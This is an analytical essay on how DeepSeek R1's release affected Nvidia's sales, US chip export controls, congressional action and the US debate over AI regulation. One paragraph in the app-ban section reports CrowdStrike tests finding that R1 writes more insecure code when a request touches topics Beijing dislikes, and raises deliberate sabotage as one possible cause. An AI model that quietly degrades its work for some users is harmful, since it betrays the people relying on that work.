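Nvidia's revenue grew 2.6-fold in 18 months, and data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the last quarter's total. The biggest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that rate they were spending about $240 billion a year on Nvidia's products, before paying for buildings, electricity or other companies' chips. Nvidia expected about $130 billion in revenue the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China. It had also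 raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it was preparing for further growth.

AI use grew much faster than chip sales. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026, about 110 times as many. The share going to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but those models processed nearly 40 times as many tokens. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Some of the increase may be due to OpenRouter's own popularity.

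Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice", which is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence. The paradox requires cheaper AI to have caused the extra demand, but models also became much more capable over the same period, and more of them worked as agents, which use many tokens per task. Chip orders might have grown even faster if models had remained expensive to run. The figures do show that the sellers' forecast was wrong, since efficient models did not stop companies from buying more chips, but not that the companies will earn their money back, which is what investors were worrying about in November 2026.

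### A fear about chips

On the day of the sell-off, many commentators took it as a sign of how the contest between the United States and China was going. Kathleen Brooks of the trading platform XTB said that China was challenging American dominance in technology, and asked whether it could "win the AI race". McKenna (2025) wrote in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that DeepSeek had undermined the perceived dominance of American companies, and quoted Andreessen's Sputnik remark to explain the fall.

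The fear that America is losing to China and the fear that companies will need fewer chips should move Nvidia's shares in opposite directions. If American leaders think they are losing an AI race, the obvious response is to buy more chips. AI shares had risen for this sort of reason a few days earlier, when Trump announced Stargate. If a Chinese company had matched o1 by spending $10 billion on computing power, Washington would have been at least as alarmed, but Nvidia's shares might well have risen. If a laboratory in California had published R1 with the same claims about cost, investors would have had the same reason to sell, even though there would have been no Sputnik moment.

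The pattern of losses fits the fear about chips much better. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company SoftBank both fell heavily, while Meta's shares rose even though it competes directly with DeepSeek in open-weight models. Some investors probably also worried about competition, which may be why Microsoft and Alphabet fell, but a cheap rival from any country would have threatened their profits.

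Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, rejected the Sputnik comparison, disagreed with the sell-off, and advised investors to buy. He argued that no major American company would build its AI systems on DeepSeek, and that launching a competitive chatbot was much easier than building the infrastructure for AI.

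## Did the release show that chip export controls had failed or that they should be tighter?

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares crashed, senators questioned Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Lutnick said that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and found ways around the rules, and he promised a very strong response (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’*, 2025).

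Others argued that if a Chinese company could match o1 while the controls were in force, the controls had failed and might even have made DeepSeek better. Both sides had roughly the same information about DeepSeek's chips but disagreed about what the company would have done with more or fewer of them.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Yasir Atalan argued in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 showed export controls "cannot kill innovation", because people who can't get the best chips will find other ways to work. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, made the same point to a House committee. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* quotes her as saying that "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better".

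Saying that the export controls failed could mean that they didn't stop DeepSeek, which is obviously true, or that they backfired, which is a much stronger claim.

V3's design provides some evidence that the export controls pushed DeepSeek to innovate. Its engineers had to work around the H800's slow links, a result of the export rules. But the features that saved the most money (the mixture of experts, the compressed memory and the 8-bit arithmetic) would be useful on any chip. Amodei thought the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since it had plenty of chips and very good engineers.

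Even if scarcity did make DeepSeek more efficient, the controls backfired only if that gain outweighed the loss of chips. A developer's capability depends on its number of chips multiplied by how much it gets out of each. Suppose the controls halve a company's chips, and the shortage pushes its engineers to get 50% more out of the rest. The company ends up with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the effective computing power it would have had. To come out ahead, it would have to more than double its efficiency through improvements it wouldn't have made without the shortage.

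DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them to get the same savings on far more chips. Amodei expected developers in both the United States and China to adopt the methods.

Atalan didn't want to abolish the controls either. He thought they would stop Chinese companies from offering AI services worldwide, because running models still takes a lot of computing power. He mainly objected to broad rules like the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to about 150 countries and might push some of them towards China. He wanted narrower controls and better enforcement.

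### Did DeepSeek slip through a gap?

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, agreed that the controls had failed but wanted more controls. In a letter to Lutnick on 3 February, Warren and Hawley (2025) called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed corporate lobbying. They said the 2022 rules left a loophole for the H800, and Chinese companies stockpiled chips while Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied to delay closing it. Brokers in Singapore and elsewhere also smuggled H100s into China. The senators thought that with prompt and properly enforced controls, DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 as effectively.

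They were right about the H800, which DeepSeek used and which the government later banned. But their statement that DeepSeek "should not have been able to acquire them" relies on hindsight, because selling H800s to China was legal until October 2023.

It's also doubtful that closing the loophole earlier would have stopped V3. Liang reportedly had 10,000 A100s before any of the controls took effect. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 could do V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations in about 12 days at top speed. At the 23% of capacity that DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, they would take about 53 days, almost exactly as long as the real run.

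This calculation overstates what DeepSeek could have done with its A100s, because they can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and DeepSeek also needed chips for the experiments that led up to V3. Still, the old stock was large enough that a ban on the H800 would probably have delayed DeepSeek's work and made it more expensive, but not prevented it.

Enforcement may also have failed. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a policy group argued in April 2025 that the cluster DeepSeek used for V3 was probably more powerful than an existing rule on chips in Chinese supercomputers allowed. If so, DeepSeek could have bought every chip legally and still broken the rule by wiring them together. American officials would find that very hard to police from outside China.

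### Amodei's argument

Amodei gave the most complete case for tighter controls, and he didn't rest it on DeepSeek having cheated. It goes like this:

1. When training becomes more efficient, companies use the savings to build better models, so demand for chips keeps rising.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
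3. Several American companies will have that many chips. China can't make enough good ones of its own, so whether it has them depends on whether it can get American ones.
4. A country can smuggle tens of thousands of chips but not millions. It is possible to hide $1 billion of trade, but hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.
5. Well-enforced export controls are therefore the only thing that can keep China from getting the chips it needs.

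Amodei thought that if China got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having AI that produces extremely fast progress in science and technology. He thought this could end badly for the United States even if the two had equally good models, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and already has a large industrial base. If China didn't get the chips, he expected a "unipolar" world, at least for a while. A temporary American lead might then become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems.

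On this argument, R1 is very weak evidence about whether the controls work, because nobody designed them to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips, which is about how many DeepSeek had. Amodei took DeepSeek's mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s as a sign of success, because without controls it would have bought only H100s. He wanted the government to ban the H20 too. He also wrote that he didn't regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to keep the medical and scientific benefits of AI from China.

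The fourth step is the best part of the argument, because it explains how export controls can work even if some chips get past them. The inference that an American lead would become a lasting one is much more speculative, and Amodei himself called it only a possibility.

### Objections

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China wouldn't need to train a powerful model because it could steal the first one almost immediately. The commenter partly answered this objection by suggesting that China might not have enough chips to run the stolen model at a useful scale. That seems right, and it changes the purpose of the controls to limiting how many copies of such a model China can run, so inference chips like the H20 would matter more.

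Others dislike the goal. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised Amodei's case as a preference for living under all-powerful AI that is American-owned rather than Chinese-owned. This is unfair to his stated aim, but he says little about why one country's decisive advantage would be safe for everyone else, or how China might behave if it believed that the United States was seeking such an advantage.

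*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, that the reasoning for more controls is circular. The controls led Nvidia to make weaker chips, a Chinese company did well with them, and American officials used the result to justify more controls. Chinese state media concluded from the same chips that the blockade had failed.

The best example is a letter that the leaders of the House committee on China sent to the national security adviser on 29 January 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They rejected the idea that R1 cast doubt on the controls, and pointed out that Liang had called the chip embargo a major obstacle. They then cited DeepSeek's success with the H800 as proof that the government must update the controls more often. The letter thus used both DeepSeek's difficulties and its success to argue for export controls.

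These two claims don't contradict each other, because export controls can work where they apply and still have gaps. But anyone who argues this way should say what result would count against the policy, and the committee didn't. Amodei more or less did, since his argument would be wrong if China could get millions of good chips despite well-enforced controls.

### What Congress asked for

The table lists the main demands and decisions after R1. Members of Congress often cited DeepSeek, while the executive branch mostly gave other reasons for its decisions.

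| Date | Demand or decision | Who cited DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | House committee leaders ask for controls on the H20 and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI | The committee leaders |
| 29 January 2025 | Hawley introduces a bill to cut AI ties with China | Hawley |
| 3 February 2025 | Warren and Hawley ask for a stronger diffusion rule and controls on the H20 | Both senators |
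| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20 | Members of Congress, beforehand |
| 16 April 2025 | House committee publishes its report on DeepSeek | The committee |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department abandons the diffusion rule | Nobody, as a reason for doing so |
| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume | Opponents |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | The government allows H200 sales under conditions | The House committee's chair, asking for strict enforcement |
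| November 2026 | The government restricts remote access to chips | Not the official announcement |

Senator Josh Hawley's bill went furthest. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), it would ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI. TechInformed (2025) reported that it would make downloading R1 illegal, with prison sentences of up to 20 years and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

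*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) objected that the bill would stifle American innovation and weaken the country's technical lead. Americans would have had to ignore methods that DeepSeek had already made available to everyone else. Senators were pursuing more modest bills in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), these would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

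### The House committee's report

The same House committee made the longest official case against DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) announced four main charges: that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers, trained its model on material taken unlawfully from American models, and runs on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them restricted.

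The committee had good grounds for some of this. DeepSeek's own privacy policy states that it stores user data in China, and its models avoid topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. But the press release exaggerates in places, such as when it claims that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85% of its responses. In the report itself, that figure applies only to politically sensitive topics.

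The committee counted more than 60,000 chips that it said "may have been obtained in circumvention" of the rules. That total combines SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips with 10,000 older A100s. Only the 10,000 H100s were banned from export to China the whole time they were on the market. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek probably did obtain smuggled chips, but they made up about a sixth of the total.

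In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, added the charge that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek to train more efficiently, citing documents obtained from Nvidia (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). This matters for the argument about scarcity because some of DeepSeek's efficiency may have come with help from its American supplier, though the letter doesn't show how much. The letter's main figure, an internal Nvidia boast that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours, is the number in DeepSeek's own paper. Moolenaar also accepted that nothing in the public record identified DeepSeek as a military contractor at the time of Nvidia's help.

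### The H20, banned and unbanned

The H20 was the first real test of whether DeepSeek's release would change policy. On 9 April 2025 National Public Radio reported that the administration had backed away from restricting the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Senators objected in a letter to Lutnick, available on the Senate Banking Committee's website, that cites the earlier letters about DeepSeek. But on the same day as the radio report, according to Nvidia, the government told the company it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion.

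Congress had asked for the H20 restriction for two and a half months, using DeepSeek as its main example. But people had been pressing for limits on the chip before R1, so DeepSeek shouldn't get all the credit. Amodei had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks before R1's release. R1 probably made the restriction easier to defend and may have brought it forward.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). Moolenaar objected in a letter on 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He argued that the H20 should be compared with the best chips China can make in large numbers, rather than with the best American chips, as people had been doing. He thought the H20 was clearly better than those Chinese chips, and proposed that the government allow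 only chips slightly better than them.

His claim that H20s had "directly enabled" the development of R1 was weaker, because DeepSeek reports training both V3 and R1 on H800s. It may well have used H20s to serve the app's millions of users, which would be a separate reason to restrict the chip.

Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, asked Lutnick what, if anything, the administration had sought or secured from China in return for the reversal (Shaheen, 2025). Her question had nothing to do with R1. By this time the controls had become part of a wider trade negotiation, in which R1, released the previous winter, mattered little.

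### The end of the diffusion rule, and the H200

Warren and Hawley had also asked the administration to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned it instead, after the industry and allies complained. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department issued guidance at the same time that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The department also planned to warn companies about letting American chips train Chinese models. So the administration was loosening the rules for most countries while still trying to hold China back.

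In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. This was a far bigger concession than the H20. Senators again wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites in its footnotes the confirmation hearing where he had promised to stop China from using American tools. The formal rule, which followed in January 2026, required exporters to certify that the chips would not serve military purposes and barred buyers from giving the Chinese armed forces remote access to them.

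Moolenaar used DeepSeek to argue that nobody could honestly make such a promise. Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer, and Chinese military hospitals and defence planning units had since reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models. The example shows how hard it is to control the uses of a chip by controlling who buys it. But DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so the Chinese military, like any other, could use R1 without DeepSeek's cooperation.

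Very few H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026; Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Yet Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

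### Bans on the app

Governments moved faster to restrict DeepSeek's app than its access to chips. Australia banned the app on government devices within about two weeks of R1's release, and several other countries imposed restrictions. In the United States, the House committee's leaders asked in January 2025 for a ban on federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models, with exceptions for intelligence and research. They also asked for limits on the use of these systems in critical infrastructure. The April report repeated these requests and extended them to government devices.

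All of these measures responded directly to DeepSeek, but they dealt with a different problem from the chip controls. A civil servant who types a confidential document into the app sends it to servers in China, whatever chips those servers contain. A ban on the app does not affect someone who downloads R1 and runs it on an American computer, which sends nothing to China.

Moolenaar thought downloaded copies were dangerous too. He cited tests by the security company CrowdStrike, which ran R1 on its own machines and found it up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike could not establish why. Sabotage is one possible explanation, but training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make it behave oddly around them.

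### Renting chips abroad

The biggest tightening of the controls came almost two years after R1. By 2026 a Chinese company could rent a banned chip in Malaysia instead of importing one. In its DeepSeek report, the House committee had recommended controls on such remote access, and the House passed a bill on the subject from Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican.

The government issued a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the old diffusion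 rule, including the controls on model weights.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the government has used since 2023. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have been almost three times the limit. A company repeating DeepSeek's run in a rented data centre would now need the data centre to have a licence.

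The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) doesn't mention DeepSeek, but states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. That is strange, since the regulation is the Commerce Department's own. The immediate cause of the rule was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, and added that "we're having a very good relationship with China right now".

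That remark explains the export decisions better than R1 does. Within 20 months, the administration restricted the H20, allowed it again, allowed the H200 and then closed the rental route. Relations with China and the pressure from Nvidia and Congress changed during that time, but DeepSeek's abilities didn't rise and fall with the decisions.

### Has China got millions of chips?

Amodei's test can now be applied, at least roughly, because the years he named have begun. China could get chips by making them, buying them legally, smuggling them or renting them abroad.

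China's own production of advanced chips looked small in 2025. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 that year, and Moolenaar compared this with the more than 14 million chips that American companies were expected to deploy. The comparison is rough, since the second figure may include many less powerful chips, and Kessler was defending the controls he ran. But even if Huawei could make five times as many chips as he estimated, it was far behind. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, had noted that there was no sizeable cluster of Huawei chips outside China, which suggested that Huawei couldn't even meet demand at home.

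Chinese manufacturers have been trying to change this. Warren and Hawley warned that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, was using American technology to make advanced chips for Huawei, and that the memory maker CXMT would soon be able to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Software is also a problem. Liu and Widder found that engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek's success but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Moving a model to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. The best argument for selling China some American chips is that customers who stay with Nvidia have less reason to do that work. The argument is less persuasive if those chips are much better than Huawei's, because China then gets the computing power as well.

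Legal sales were much larger. The House committee's report put Nvidia's production for the Chinese market at more than a million chips since March 2024. By count, that is close to Amodei's "millions", but an H20 does only about 15% as many calculations per second as an H100. A million H20s are therefore equivalent to about 150,000 H100s for training, and to more than that for running models.

The figures for smuggling are the most awkward for Amodei. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis now believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Elon Musk's company xAI has planned a data centre with a million chips and up to two gigawatts of power. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 750,000 chips, and at Amodei's price of $20,000 each they would cost $15 billion. He had thought that even $10 billion would be hard to hide.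 (SemiAnalysis did manage to count the chips, so perhaps nobody hid them very well, but they still arrived.)

This is one firm's estimate, and the conversion into chips could easily be off by a third. If it is about right, smuggling can work on a much larger scale than Amodei expected, though still short of millions of chips. His defenders can fairly reply that he meant well-enforced controls and these weren't well enforced, but then the need for much better enforcement is a serious weakness in the policy.

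The new rule is meant to close the fourth route. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, and expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them overseas. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so it's too early to know how well the rule works.

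In April 2026, CAISI measured Chinese models as about eight months behind in ability, much the same as when V3 came out. Amodei had expected the controls to greatly widen the gap in computing power with the next generation of data centres. The controls may have kept the gap in ability from closing, or smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation may have kept it from growing. Its size fits either explanation, so it can't settle the debate over export controls that R1 started.

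## Did the shock speed up American AI programmes or loosen the rules?

Trade talks explain the chip decisions of 2025 and 2026 better than R1 does. R1 had even less to do with the best-known changes to American AI programmes and safety rules, because most of them came before 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares crashed and politicians started talking about DeepSeek.

The table grades each event's link to DeepSeek. The link is "stated" if the people responsible named DeepSeek as a reason or as evidence. It is "plausible" if the event came after the alarm and is consistent with it, but other causes could also explain the event. It is "absent" if the event came before the alarm.

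| Date | Event | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | A congressional commission calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" | Absent |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Absent |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | Absent |
| 23 January | Trump signs a replacement order | Absent |
| 27 January | Sam Altman promises to bring releases forward | Stated |
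| 27 January | David Sacks uses R1 to defend the repeal | Stated, a week after the decision |
| Late January | Meta reportedly sets up "war rooms" | Stated |
| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance criticises AI regulation in Paris | Plausible |
| 13 March | OpenAI sends the government its policy proposals | Stated |
| 8 May | The Senate holds a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" | Plausible |
| 22 May | The House passes a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Plausible |
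| July | The administration publishes its AI Action Plan | Absent for the decision to write it, plausible for its contents |

### Decisions that came first

Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt mostly with the government's own use of AI and with technical standards, but it also used national security powers from the Korean War era to scrutinise the riskiest commercial systems. Trump told a rally in Iowa that December that he would cancel the order on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (The White House, 2025).

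China was already part of the argument. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen worried on a podcast in the summer of 2024 that America would hamstring itself with regulation "while China lights up on this". His business partner Ben Horowitz said they had discussed the party's proposals with Trump at a dinner. When Sacks wrote on 27 January that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies, he was making an argument that Andreessen had made about six months earlier, using the same verb.

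The replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directs agencies to suspend or undo anything from Biden's order that conflicts with this policy, and gives officials 180 days to write an action plan. It mentions neither China nor DeepSeek. Eric Gastfriend of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "placeholder" in a press statement. Fortune (2025) also reported his view that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the repeal.

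Stargate was also well under way. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised $500 billion for data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, and construction had already begun in Texas. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a November 2024 article about OpenAI's earlier pitch to the White House for a five-gigawatt data centre that could cost $100 billion. If anything, the alarm over DeepSeek put Stargate in doubt, since investors sold shares in its partners Oracle and SoftBank. The project still went ahead, and in May Altman told senators he had just visited the site in Abilene, Texas.

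The call for an AI Manhattan Project came even earlier. In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. MeriTalk reported that this was the top of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report.

In February, Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners whether DeepSeek had made the matter more urgent. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the programme, said he had told his colleagues from the start to assume that China could surprise them at any time. Randall Schriver said the timing was "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls. Like Schumer and Cruz, they saw R1 as support for a proposal they had already made.

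Some of Trump's officials rejected the commission's premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. Sacks described winning as having the world run on American technology. Officials who think this way have little reason to want a crash programme to build AGI, however good the latest Chinese model is.

### What the companies did

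R1 had a more direct effect on American AI companies. Nolan reported in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* that Altman promised on 27 January to move up some of OpenAI's releases in response to DeepSeek's "impressive model". This is the clearest case of R1 speeding something up, but it's hard to say by how much, because companies keep most of their planned release dates private. An earlier release may also just mean that the public gets a finished model a few weeks sooner, possibly after less testing, and not that the research is going any faster.

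Meta reportedly assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had trained a model that might beat the next version of Llama. DeepSeek had published much of how it did this. The war rooms are evidence that Meta wanted to copy DeepSeek's methods, as Amodei had expected American companies to do.

Meta also raised its planned capital spending to $65 billion a few days after the Stargate announcement. Nolan describes this as part of a spending boom already under way, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek prompted the increase.

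### R1 as an argument against rules

Sacks claimed in his post that Biden's order had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not."

The order's main reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth of that, so an American company could have trained the same model without reporting it. OpenAI had also released o1 while the order was in force. R1 therefore doesn't seem to be evidence that the order had done any damage.

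Sacks was wrong about China too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before public release. The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed its assessment. The rules mostly concern political content, so they are not a model for AI safety, but they do slow companies down.

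Vance told the AI summit in Paris on 11 February that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He had made a similar complaint at a Senate hearing in July 2024, so DeepSeek's release is not needed to explain that part of the speech. His warning to other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI fits better with the alarm about a popular Chinese app.

In its 13 March submission for the administration's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It argued that state AI laws could weaken both the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. R1 was poor evidence for either request, because no state safety law had slowed the American companies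 that DeepSeek was catching up with. California's SB 1047, the bill those companies had fought hardest, never became law.

By May the industry was much more openly hostile to regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, contrasts Altman's testimony on 8 May with an appearance two years earlier, when he embraced regulation. This time he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". He said government technical standards could help but didn't think they were needed. He favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

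Cruz, Cantwell and Altman did not mention DeepSeek in their opening statements. Cruz's main example was Europe. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now over 50% larger, mainly because of technology and shale. He blamed European regulation for much of the difference. This argument is separate from the one about China, and it is disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, and restrictive immigration and labour rules than to regulation of technology.

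Cruz also praised a temporary ban on internet taxes that Congress had passed in 1998 to keep states from each making their own rules. Two weeks after his remarks, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it, but it didn't become law. R1 may have helped the ban pass the House. Large companies' wish to deal with one government instead of fifty may have helped too, and they would have wanted that without R1.

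The AI Action Plan came out in July, at the end of the 180 days set by Trump's January order. According to Transformer, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI rules and having the government buy more AI, especially for defence. Its first line describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance in AI". Trump had set that goal four days before the crash, so R1 can at most have influenced how officials proposed to reach it.

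### Does deregulation buy a lead?

All these arguments assume that fewer rules will help the United States stay ahead. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and uses DeepSeek as one of his main examples. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety oversight now in order to win, and plans to tidy up afterwards. He argues that it makes sense only on three assumptions:

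1. **Durable lead.** A burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals can't quickly erase.
2. **Low drag.** Rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race. (The name is confusing, since the assumption is that the drag is high.)
3. **Net security benefit.** Getting there first makes the country safer by more than hasty, lightly governed releases make it less safe.

The policy needs all three. If the three are independent and someone is 70% sure of each, that person should be only 34% sure that the policy will work.

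Against the first assumption, Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index on the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

| Test | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 9.3%, January 2024 | 1.7%, February 2025 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points, end of 2023 | 0.3 points, end of 2024 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 24.3 points, end of 2023 | 1.6 points, end of 2024 |

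The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to rapidly falling costs, companies publishing their work, and researchers changing jobs. He cites DeepSeek as a company that reached the frontier with far less money, though he notes that its full development cost was probably much higher than $6 million.

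These figures exaggerate the convergence, because models near the top of a test's scale can't have very different scores. CAISI's harder tests still showed a gap of about eight months in 2026. The shortness of that gap supports Abiri, but a country that is always eight months ahead has a lasting lead, even though each of its models soon loses its advantage. Whether the lead justifies the sacrifice depends on how much eight months is worth. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive.

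Abiri's evidence against the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. The British financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms test new products under supervision, cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The time taken to review drugs in America fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He also cites studies of environmental rules that led companies to innovate. These examples show that good rules needn't cause long delays, but not that any particular AI rule would be good. Abiri himself mentions the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

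Cruz, like Abiri, wanted a sandbox for AI. He presented it as a way to remove barriers and as an alternative to regulation, while Abiri offers it as evidence for regulation.

On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation removes the tools a country would use against the dangers of its own AI. Those dangers are faked media and cyberattacks in the short run, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. If rivals acquire the same abilities within months, the country also faces those dangers from abroad, with fewer defences. The argument is persuasive for rules such as those for screening synthetic DNA orders, which protect against a misused model wherever it came from. It is less persuasive for rules that bind only American developers, because those can't stop anyone from misusing a Chinese model.

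### The case for moving faster

Amodei gave ChinaTalk a more careful argument than Sacks's for staying ahead. He said that if the United States and China are level, neither can stop to make its systems safe, because the other will overtake it. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Amodei thought two years was the largest lead possible, so his argument doesn't depend on a permanent lead. He accepted that China would jump ahead if America slowed down on its own, and called that objection to American safety laws "absolutely correct".

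But this is an argument for having a lead, and deregulation is only one possible way to get it. Amodei said a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He therefore preferred export controls, though he expected to need some of both. He also pointed out that a law can bind all American companies at once, so none has to fear that a less careful domestic competitor will overtake it.

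Using a lead for safety work depends heavily on the size of the lead. With a lead of eight months, six months of safety work would leave only two. The plan also works only if the leader actually pauses to do that work. In Washington in 2025, most of the people demanding a bigger lead were not offering to use it for safety work.

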